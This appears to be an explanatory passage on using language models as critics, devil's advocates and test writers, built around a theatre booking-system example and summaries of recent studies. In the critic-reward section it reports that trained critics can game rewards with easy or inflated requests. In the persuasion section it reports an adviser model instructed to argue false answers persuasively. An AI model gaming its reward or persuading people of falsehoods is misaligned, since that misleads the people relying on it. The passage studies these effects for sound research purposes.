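Few collections of compared answers include human critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, had them for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. A model learned from these how to list the points that a good critique should cover, and it then wrote lists for the other pairs. A second model marks each listed point as covered, missing or misstated. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points in those three groups, then:

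F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A misstated point lowers both precision and recall, so it counts twice in the denominator of F1. With two points covered, one missing and one misstated, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57 again.

Li and colleagues tested this reward by removing it and keeping the rest of their method. With the model Gemma 3 12B, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 68.2%.

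The researchers defined "unreliable" as low agreement with a human critique, so the first result partly measures what they had trained for. A separate test, in which two other models used the critiques to revise answers, gives better support. The answers improved more with critiques from this method than with those from rival methods.

The formula from Li and colleagues counts only the points on the list, so an invented objection about something else doesn't lower the critic's score. Their critic doesn't seem to have added many such objections, since its critiques were about as long as those from other methods.

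Any reward for agreeing with a person's critique has another weakness, because people miss flaws too. A correct objection that the person overlooked gets no reward, and in the version from Wang and colleagues it lowers precision. CriticGPT found many bugs that experienced programmers missed. If those programmers had written the reference critiques, this reward would have discouraged CriticGPT from reporting those bugs.

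### Rewarding quality or improvement

Two other rewards need no human critiques. One comes from a model that judges the critique without seeing any revision, and the other depends on whether the revision is better than the draft. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) compares these two rewards with a third that combines them.

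The writer and the critic both started as Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques, and the writer revised the draft once in response to each. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, supplied the rewards, and training made the critic more likely to produce critiques that scored above the average of their group of four.

The quality reward was the average of six marks for properties such as specificity and faithfulness to the draft. The improvement reward was 1 if the revision was better than the draft, 0.5 if it was about equal and 0 if it was worse. For the combined reward, the judge saw the request, draft, critique and revision, and gave one score for whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect of the work improved.

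To compare the critics, the researchers had the same untrained writer revise the same drafts using each critic's feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 points out of 100 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback for the writer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B without critic training | 1.49 |
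| Critique from the critic trained on quality | 1.90 |
| Critique from the critic trained on improvement | 2.11 |
| Critique from the critic trained on the combined reward | 2.78 |

All three trained critics beat a model about 15 times their size. The writer gained 0.97 points without any critique, about half of what it gained with the critic trained on quality or the one trained on improvement.

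The scores for the three rewards differ by less than a point, and a model assigned them. People judged a later test, after the researchers had trained writer models on the revisions. They preferred the writer trained with the combined critic on 35 prompts and the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 7, with 7 ties. That test did not compare the three rewards with each other.

A critic can get higher quality marks by asking for extensive changes. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two untrained critics reviewed a martial-arts story. The smaller critic asked for a rival and a stronger mentor, and the writer made most of those changes. The larger one asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique got a higher quality mark (9.0 against 8.3 out of 10), but the writer scored only 3.5 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following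 the smaller critic's. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem. Across 1,000 drafts, larger critics still led to slightly better revisions on average.

A critic can also score well on quality with objections that sound right but are false. Wang and colleagues labelled a small sample of 49 critiques by hand and asked models which ones were sound. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly. Comparing their main points with a human critique gave the right answer 86% of the time.

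The improvement reward encourages the critic to make easy requests. Suppose the critic could ask the theatre's model either to make the ticket email clearer or to handle repeated payment confirmations. The writer succeeds with the email 90% of the time and with the confirmations 40% of the time. A success earns 1, and a failed attempt leaves the draft about as good as before, which earns 0.5 on average. The email request then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the confirmation request averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Training would favour the email request, because a small improvement earns as much as a repair that prevents duplicate tickets. The critic can also earn the reward when the writer ignores the critique and improves something else.

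The combined reward makes both tricks harder because the judge assesses whether the weakness was important and whether the writer acted on the critique. The reward still depends on the writer's ability, so a serious objection that is too hard for the writer to address may earn less than a moderate one the writer can handle.

Kim and colleagues deliberately trained critics to suit a particular writer. After further training on the revisions, Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with a critic trained for it and 2.29 with one trained for a smaller Llama model. This fit can be a drawback when people read the critiques. The theatre's engineers could rebuild the whole payment step, but a critic trained with a weak writer may have learned not to suggest that.

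## Counterarguments for people making a decision

People found more flaws with help from a trained critic, and researchers could check this because they had hidden some of the flaws themselves. Many decisions can't be checked this way. Suppose a ticketing company offers to rent the theatre a ready-made booking system for £1 a ticket, and the theatre sells 40,000 tickets a year. Building its own system would cost £60,000, and one engineer, Priya, would maintain it. The team favours building, but it can't test whether that is the better choice, because the theatre will only see how one option turns out.

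A team can use a model to generate arguments against the option it prefers. These arguments may change people's minds without improving the decision, and an experiment can show whether the decision improved only if the researchers know which choice was right.

### Three ways to ask

A devil's advocate attacks the current favourite, whatever it is. Groups have long given this role to one of their members, but Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, list two drawbacks. People argue less convincingly for a view they don't hold, and they worry about how colleagues will treat them afterwards. A model has no place in the group to lose. The theatre's request could be:

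> We plan to build our own booking system instead of renting one. Argue against building. Give at most three reasons, and name the fact in our notes that each one depends on.

A useful reply might be that only Priya will know the code, so if she is ill in December, nobody can repair a fault while the Christmas show is on sale.

That is a reason to worry about building, but renting might be worse. To find out what the team would be giving up, it can ask for the strongest case for the rejected option:

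> We have decided against renting. Write the case for renting that a well-informed supporter would make, in under 100 words. Do not criticise the other option.

The model might generate this argument: "The rented system already sells tickets for other theatres, so its worst faults have probably been found. The contract lasts one year, so a mistake would cost about £40,000 and could be undone." If the best case for renting is still weak, the team has more reason not to rent.

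A pre-mortem assumes that the plan has failed and asks why:

> It is a year from now. We built the system, and the project failed. List five separate causes. For each, give the earliest sign we could have noticed.

One answer might be: "The Christmas sale was the first time that more than 50 customers had used the system at once. The earliest sign was that the team postponed the October trial." The team can watch for signs like this even if it goes ahead. But a model told to assume failure will always produce causes, so the list isn't evidence that failure is likely. The causes may also overlap. For example, "Priya left" and "nobody could repair the fault" are one cause if hiring a second engineer would deal with both.

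The experiments below tested devil's advocates and counterarguments, some of which also argued for the rejected option, but none of the experiments tested a pre-mortem.

### Decisions with a known right answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, recruited 414 people online and put them in groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw four of the ratings, and each member alone saw two more. The researchers arranged the ratings so that every member started with a different favourite:

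| Who is counting | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A group could identify candidate A reliably only by pooling what its members knew. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat and could send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. It sent the devil's advocate message when members agreed quickly without raising objections. The message named the group's favourite and argued for a rival in fewer than 75 words. The model had access only to what the members had written, so it did not have the answer.

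The model improved groups' decisions as well as changing minds. Only 15 of the 46 groups without a model chose correctly (32.6%), compared with 26 of the 46 groups where the model wrote to everyone together (56.5%) and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the model could have multiplied the odds of a correct choice by anywhere from 1.15 to 6.28.

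It is also unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed. Nearly everyone with a model received a summary, while 56% of people in the private version and 76% in the shared version saw a devil's advocate message. The researchers did not test the three kinds of message separately. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member when the other two already favored candidate A.

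The earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues varied only the devil's advocate. Groups recruited online read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then voted. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases, but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few earlier crimes, because the researchers had deliberately left such people out of its training data.

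GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in some groups and argued against either RiskComp or the majority of the group. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout. Other groups had no devil's advocate. The version that argued against RiskComp throughout helped groups follow RiskComp when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on how well groups judged when to follow RiskComp.

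The improvement came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, not from cases where the program was close to guessing. A devil's advocate may therefore help least in the cases where people need it most. The groups with the most effective version made the most accurate decisions but gave their own decisions and teamwork the lowest ratings, so a team could easily discard a good devil's advocate if it judged it by how the meeting felt.

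### Changed minds without a right answer

Most design decisions have no correct answer to check against. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work and 15 worked through written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The other 15 received eight objections, in two rounds of four, from an agent based on GPT-4.1. All 45 then revised their drafts.

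| Average per student | Own review | Written instructions | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Did you reconsider what makes a design effective?" (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "Did the activity change your design thinking?" (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students edited significantly more with either the agent or the instructions than when they reviewed on their own, and the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant. A page of good questions may therefore provide much of the benefit without an agent. The instructions also seemed to discourage new ideas, and three students who had them changed nothing. One said that imagining the objections of the people affected "brought all those ideas down".

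The agent's objections were more specific. One student had planned for software to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel the city had discarded their effort, and the student changed the plan so that a second person's name would be added to the existing report.

Nobody outside the experiment judged whether the revised designs were better. The students' ratings of their own designs did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the experiment shows only that the objections made people reconsider and edit.

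Across different students' designs, the agent also kept raising accessibility, privacy, reluctance to use automation and the wish for other ways to report a problem. Its objections are a reasonable checklist of common concerns, but they don't show how many residents share those concerns. Students could also mark parts of a design as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 did so, several of them to protect their plans to use a chatbot or other AI. If the theatre's team can exempt its favourite assumption in the same way, the devil's advocate won't challenge it.

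In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 about two moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person, read aloud an argument that ChatGPT had written against their side, and then rated the act again.

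| Share who changed sides | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% | 32.3% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% | 36.9% |

The age difference in changing sides could be due to chance (p = 0.08), though older people's ratings moved significantly further on the switch dilemma. On the footbridge dilemma, older people who changed sides had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to change sides, but trust in AI made no detectable difference.

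Everyone in the experiment saw a counterargument, so some of them might have changed their answer simply because they were asked twice. The experiment also did not compare these counterarguments with ones from a person. Because the researchers had prepared an argument against each side, the same procedure could push two people in opposite directions. They could not both be moving towards a better judgement, so the share who changed sides, 30% or more, measures only influence.

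### Good arguments for false claims

A devil's advocate has to argue for its side whether or not that side is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the advocate is wrong. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions from a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary.

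The adviser was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. This was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In half the conditions, students saw the correct answer after each piece of advice. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, and others saw only a message that named one answer as correct.

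| Share who gave up their correct answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance). The conversations persuaded far more people than the bare messages did, so the arguments had an effect beyond the adviser's authority. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's later mistake. For a decision like the theatre's, feedback may arrive a year late or never.

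True claims had an advantage in some conditions. During the first four conversations of the same experiment, when students had no feedback, the adviser persuaded them in 81% of its attempts to argue for a true answer and 48% of its attempts to argue for a false one. Students had been fairly confident about these questions. In the first experiment, the researchers chose a final question on which each student had little confidence, and the adviser did no better with true answers (76%) than with false ones (82%). People seem to need some knowledge of a subject before a true argument has an advantage, and those who ask a model for counterarguments may lack that knowledge.

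The number of claims also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far models and people could change British participants' views on policy through text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them 4.6 points further.

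The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the types of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

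Five to ten months later, the models' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a team that signs a contract on the day it reads the argument decides before the influence fades. Limiting the model to three reasons, as the theatre's request did, leaves fewer claims to check and removes some of the persuasive effect of having many arguments.

### Hearing both sides

One possible protection is to have the model argue for both options. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and an early model, GPT-3.5. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. People answered alone, discussed the question with the model and answered again. Half of them first read the model's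 arguments for both answers.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the discussion. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting them. Those who had read both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two groups differed more clearly on the questions the model had got wrong, where people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence here for two-sided arguments, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it includes only one question per person. Across both groups, 72 people were right when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the discussion. Many of the other people had caught the model contradicting itself, which newer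 models may do less often.

Reading both sides also made people less willing in general to move towards the model's answer, which helps when the model is wrong and can hurt when it is right. A self-critique loop that fixes some answers and breaks others has the same trade-off. If people reject 30% of the model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, they are 3.75 percentage points more accurate than if they always accepted its answer when the model is right 75% of the time, but 1.5 points less accurate when it is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not find such a loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. But the probabilities people gave were less accurate overall after reading both sides, partly because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024, with weak models as the judges, that hearing an opponent helped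 when the main model was wrong and hurt when it was right.

More help from the same model is not always useful. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers and arguments on 48 questions, and about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

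In debate, the formal version of two-sided argument, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and reply to each other's points, and then a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. It works only if the judge tends to find true arguments more convincing than false ones. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had no advantage on questions people were unsure about, which is a reason to doubt that this condition will hold. But their adviser faced no opponent, and an opponent might point out errors that a listener would miss.

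Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right only half the time. An ordinary devil's advocate is close to this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, tested human judges with consultancy, two kinds of debate and two kinds of group discussion. If that finding holds more widely, a person, not a cheaper model, should judge the theatre's debate.

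A team deciding whether to build or rent could run a small debate between two model sessions. Each team member first writes down a choice and a level of confidence, so any later change is visible. One fresh session then argues for building and another for renting. Both get the same notes and can give up to three reasons. Each session then sees the other's case and replies once.

The team has no oracle for the decision, but it can check many of the claims involved. It can ask Priya whether she plans to stay, look up the notice period in the ticketing company's contract, and ask another theatre that rents the system how often it fails. Checking before the vote gives the team some of the feedback that protected people from a bad adviser.

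## Edge cases for software and engineered systems

If the theatre builds its own system, the team can run it as often as they like to look for inputs that make it fail. They can't compare building with renting this way, because they can't repeat next year with the other choice.

Suppose the team has fixed the three flaws its reviewer found. The server now refunds a payment if the payer no longer has the hold, and it ignores any confirmation whose payment number it has already received.

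### From assumptions to tests

One way to find edge cases is to list what the design takes for granted, negate each assumption, combine the negations two at a time, and turn every sequence that might cause a failure into a test. A model can do most of this from the design document:

> List everything this design assumes about customers, messages, clocks and machines. For each assumption, describe a realistic event that would make it false. Then combine the events in pairs, and give any sequence, with times, that breaks a requirement.

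For the theatre, the list might contain six assumptions:

- A customer pays once for a seat.
- The server handles one event at a time.
- A confirmation arrives before the hold ends.
- Each confirmation arrives once.
- The server runs without interruption.
- The clock moves forward steadily.

Six assumptions give six single negations and 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, few enough to work through one by one. Four of these 21 situations cause failures in the repaired design:

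| What happens | Sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The clock jumps | The server stores the end of each hold in local time. In late March, Anna takes seat F12 at 00:55, so her hold should end at 01:05. Five minutes later, the clocks go forward from 01:00 to 02:00. | Anna loses her hold after five minutes |
| A customer pays twice, and the server handles two events at once | Anna clicks "Pay" twice, and the payment company confirms two payments with different numbers in the same second. Both checks find that Anna has the hold before either marks the seat sold. | Anna gets two tickets for F12 and no refund |
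| A confirmation arrives just as the hold ends, and the server handles two events at once | Step 5 looks for a payment and finds none. Before it frees the seat, step 4 marks the seat sold and emails Anna a ticket. Step 5 then sets the seat to "free". | Ben can buy F12 too |
| The server stops, and a confirmation arrives twice | The server records Anna's payment number but crashes before emailing her ticket. The company resends the confirmation, and the restarted server ignores it as a repeat. | Anna pays and gets nothing |

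Pairs of events are worth the effort because a repair may handle each event alone but not both together. If Anna's two payments arrived a minute apart, the server would refund the second one, because her hold would already have become a sale. The last failure is a side effect of the repair for repeated confirmations, because the original design would have sent Anna her ticket when the confirmation came again.

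Models are worse at finding bugs that depend on several conditions or operations. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked eight models to write tests that exposed them. On average, the models found 66% of the bugs that depended on one condition, 60% of those that needed several conditions at once, and 51% of those that involved several operations.

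A test for Anna's two payments could look like this, using the team's simulation of the system:

```python
def test_two_payments_in_the_same_second():
    theatre = Simulation()
    theatre.hold("Anna", "F12")
    theatre.confirm_together("Anna", "F12", payments=[101, 102])
    assert theatre.tickets("F12") == 1
    assert theatre.refunds("Anna") == 1
```

The test fails if the condition on any "assert" line is false. The `confirm_together` command has to make both checks run before either one changes the record, which would rarely happen with ordinary timing.

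The team should also try to reproduce the failure through the real website, to confirm that a customer can cause it. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a tool that does this kind of check on possible bugs it identifies deep inside a program, by generating inputs for the whole system. The tool found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems that their developers had already tested.

### Rules that must always hold

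A test like the one above covers a single sequence of events. In property-based testing, a programmer instead writes a rule that must hold for every valid input, called a property, and a generator that produces inputs at random. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the aim as checking that, for every input *x*:

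pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here pre(*x*) means that the input is valid, *f*(*x*) is the program's output, and *P* is the property. In the theatre example, *x* is a sequence of holds, payments, delays and crashes, and *f*(*x*) is the resulting list of tickets and refunds. *P* could be "no seat has more than one ticket, and every payment leads to one ticket or one refund".

Hypothesis, a widely used testing library for Python, tries 100 inputs by default. When one breaks the rule, the library looks for a smaller input that also breaks it. A failing sequence of 40 events might shrink to one hold and two payments.

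Random inputs can easily miss a rare case. If the generator picks a confirmation's arrival time at random from the 3,600 seconds in an hour, it has a 1 in 3,600 chance of picking the exact second when the hold ends. Over 100 inputs, the chance of picking that second at least once is 1 − (3,599/3,600)¹⁰⁰, or about 3%. If the generator instead chooses at random between "just before", "exactly when" and "just after" the hold ends, 100 inputs are almost certain to include the exact second. The list of negated assumptions shows which moments to test this way.

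Programmers find it hard to think of useful rules, and a model can propose them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, proposes rules, writes and runs the tests, and reports failures that it classifies as real bugs. One rule was that random numbers drawn from a distribution with no negative values should never be negative. NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, broke this rule because of a rounding problem, and its maintainers accepted a fix.

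The agent tested 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports. A model scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed a random 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be real bugs worth reporting. These shares could be lower among all 984 because the sample left out the lowest-scoring reports. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a stricter scale, 18 described real bugs. At $5.56 per report, each real bug cost about $10 to find.

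Some false reports came from reasonable rules. For example, the agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday. It didn't for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended.

Naziri and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and tested ten programs, including databases and compilers. They reported 180 bugs. The maintainers have answered 112 of these reports, confirming 109 and rejecting 3. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones.

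The rejection rate was low largely because the researchers filtered the test failures before reporting the 180 bugs. They used a model to discard false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves. In a separate run, only 9 of the 30 raw failures they examined were real. A team that uses such tests should expect to do similar work.

Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or similar errors. In the other 156, the program returned a wrong result without reporting an error, so finding them required a rule about what the result should be. For example, a scheduling program listed a job for a Monday when its manual implied that the job should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

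The instructions also affect how many bugs a model looks for. In *PBT-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the planted bugs when the researchers asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after one bug. It found 81% when they asked for property-based tests of the whole specification. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83%.

In a sample of bugs that models' property-based tests missed, 31% were missed because the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed them. Another 31% were missed because the input generator's range didn't include those inputs. For example, a theatre test that discards any confirmation after ten minutes as invalid could never reveal the late-payment flaw. The team should therefore check which inputs a generated test excludes, as well as the rule it tests.

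### When a test repeats the bug

Suppose the programmer sets the seat hold to five minutes instead of ten by mistake. A model asked to test this code may copy the five minutes from it and write a test that checks that the seat is free after that time. The test will pass until someone corrects the timer, and its failure will then make the correction look like a mistake.

Deciding what a program should output is called the oracle problem, and the program's own code is a poor guide to the answer. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an early example in which a model rejected a correct expected value because the buggy code returned a different number.

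In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4 to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault.

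Test generators would normally lose even those few tests that reveal a fault, because they revise a failing test until it passes on the code they see and discard it if it still fails. The researchers kept such tests to count them. They also followed the tests that enforced a fault through several later changes to each project, and 83 to 91% of those tests still enforced it.

The remedy is to take the expected results from a specification. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had models write small programs from short descriptions that left out some of the rules. Thirty of the programs had bugs. Another model then wrote the same number of tests for each program under different instructions, without using the code to decide the expected results.

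| What the test writer received | Buggy programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The description, with a request to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The description, with a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Property-based tests written from the short description caught 28, but 2 of the 15 test sets also rejected a correct program because the model had invented a rule that "IIII" is not a valid Roman numeral. Tests written from the full list caught 30, but only 6 after the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs.

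A model can suggest an unusual input even when the specification doesn't define the correct result. For example, the theatre's design doesn't specify who gets the seat if a confirmation arrives exactly when the hold ends. If the model writes both the input and the expected result, the expected result will be a guess. The team should decide what should happen and add the rule to the specification before asking for the test.

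Reading the code still helps to find test inputs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 25 applications that AI had written from detailed requirements. One agent used only the code, while the other first wrote its rules from the requirements and then read the code for inputs that might break those rules.

| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
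| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

The two agents found similar numbers of bugs, but only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs appeared on both lists. A model decided which failures were bugs and which were duplicates. People checked 25 of the bugs and agreed that all 25 were real.

The two agents also found different kinds of bugs. About half of the bugs that only the code-based agent found involved badly formed input, such as a nonsensical quantity that crashed a shopping cart. The agent that started from the requirements found more errors in how features worked. For example, it found that in a copy of GitHub, a site for sharing code, two people could save changes at the same moment and both receive confirmation, but one person's changes disappeared. The code had no comments about simultaneous changes, so the code-based agent had no claim to test.

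The source of a rule also matters for the repair. In a chat application, one part of the program let a member remove someone of equal rank, while another part hid the button for doing so. Both agents found this contradiction. The requirements allowed the removal, but the code-based agent proposed a repair that would have blocked it.

### Checking whether the tests catch anything

A test can run every line of a program without checking anything useful. Programmers call the share of lines that the tests run "coverage". If the theatre's tests run every line but check only that no error message appears, coverage is 100%, but the server could still sell seat F12 twice.

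Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect small changes to its code. A tool makes one such change, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Suppose a tool creates three mutants of the booking system. One no longer checks whose hold a payment completes, one leaves out refunds, and one ends holds after nine minutes instead of ten. Tests that check only for error messages kill none of them. Adding a late payment and counting the tickets and refunds kills the first two, for a score of 67%. The third survives until someone tests a payment at nine and a half minutes. Survivors like this one show which test to write next, but others can be ignored because their changes don't affect what the program does.

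*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing to assess generated tests for 100 short pieces of code. Coverage was close to its maximum for every model and prompt, so it could not distinguish better tests from worse ones. The models' tests killed 90 to 96% of mutants on average, and human-written tests killed 88%. The researchers left out tests that failed to run, so these averages cover different pieces of code and don't establish that the models did better. The choice of model affected the mutation score about four times as much as the choice of prompt, though both effects were small.

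A model can also use the surviving mutants as feedback. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that does this and scored about 89% on two collections of Java problems.

Mutation testing uses the current program as the standard, so a high score does not mean that the program is correct. If the code mistakenly sets a timer to five minutes instead of ten and the tests check for five, a mutant that changes the timer to ten would fix the program, but the tests would kill it and their score would rise. Mutation testing is therefore useful only after the team has checked the tests' expected results against the specification.

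### Hazards in physical systems and organisations

Engineers had systematic ways to list failures long before language models. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military formalised in 1949. Engineers take each part of a system and record how it could fail, why, and with what effect. The first row below simplifies a car-industry example from Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. The second applies the method to the theatre.

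| Part | Cause | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of a car-window motor that directs current to its coils | A support for a carbon brush bends | It sometimes connects the wrong coils | The motor turns too slowly and weakly |
| Ticket scanner at the theatre door | The internet connection fails | It can't check tickets | The queue grows and the show starts late |

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, is closer to negating assumptions. Engineers apply words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each flow in a plant and ask what would happen. For the theatre, applying "late" to payment confirmations leads directly to the late-payment flaw.

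Younus and colleagues note that FMEA tends to miss interactions between parts. Suppose the scanner fails and staff check names against a list printed at six o'clock. Ben bought his ticket online at half past six, so he isn't on the list and staff turn him away. The website, the scanner and the printed list each have their own row in the table, but someone would notice this problem only by considering all three together.

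A model can fill in such a table quickly, and the result may look expert. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, asked models to recreate parts of an expert's engineering documents. With careful prompting, a program that measures text similarity could not tell the best results from the expert's work. When the researchers examined the content, they found three serious problems, which are easy to imagine in the theatre's case:

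- **Premature requirements.** The document demands a second internet connection before anyone has asked how often the first one fails.
- **Unsupported numbers.** It states that the scanner will fail on 0.5% of evenings, with no data behind the figure.
- **Too much detail.** It specifies a particular battery when "the scanner must work for three hours without mains power" would be enough.

The models in that study are old, and the documents covered more than hazards. Unsupported numbers are still a particular risk in FMEA because engineers often rank failures by multiplying three scores, each from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A failure scored 8, 3 and 4 gets 96. If the model guessed the 3 and the true value is 6, the product should be 192, and the failure may belong near the top of the list.

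*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models for safety analysis, 29 of them about FMEA. Models produced useful suggestions quickly, but they also missed rare hazards and wrote generic or duplicate entries. Many of the studies used small examples or public ones that the models might have seen in training, so there is little firm evidence on how many hazards models find compared with experts. The review proposes comparing models' lists with experts' on unpublished cases, and measuring duplicates and unsupported claims as well as coverage.

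### Finding what a hazard list leaves out

The theatre's team can find gaps by putting the hazards in a grid, with a row for each part of the system, including staff and outside companies, and a column for each kind of failure, such as "missing", "late", "repeated" and "wrong". Five differently worded entries about the internet connection will go in the same cell. For each empty cell, the team needs to add either a hazard or a reason why none exists. A second grid, with the parts along both sides, shows which interactions between parts have no hazards listed.

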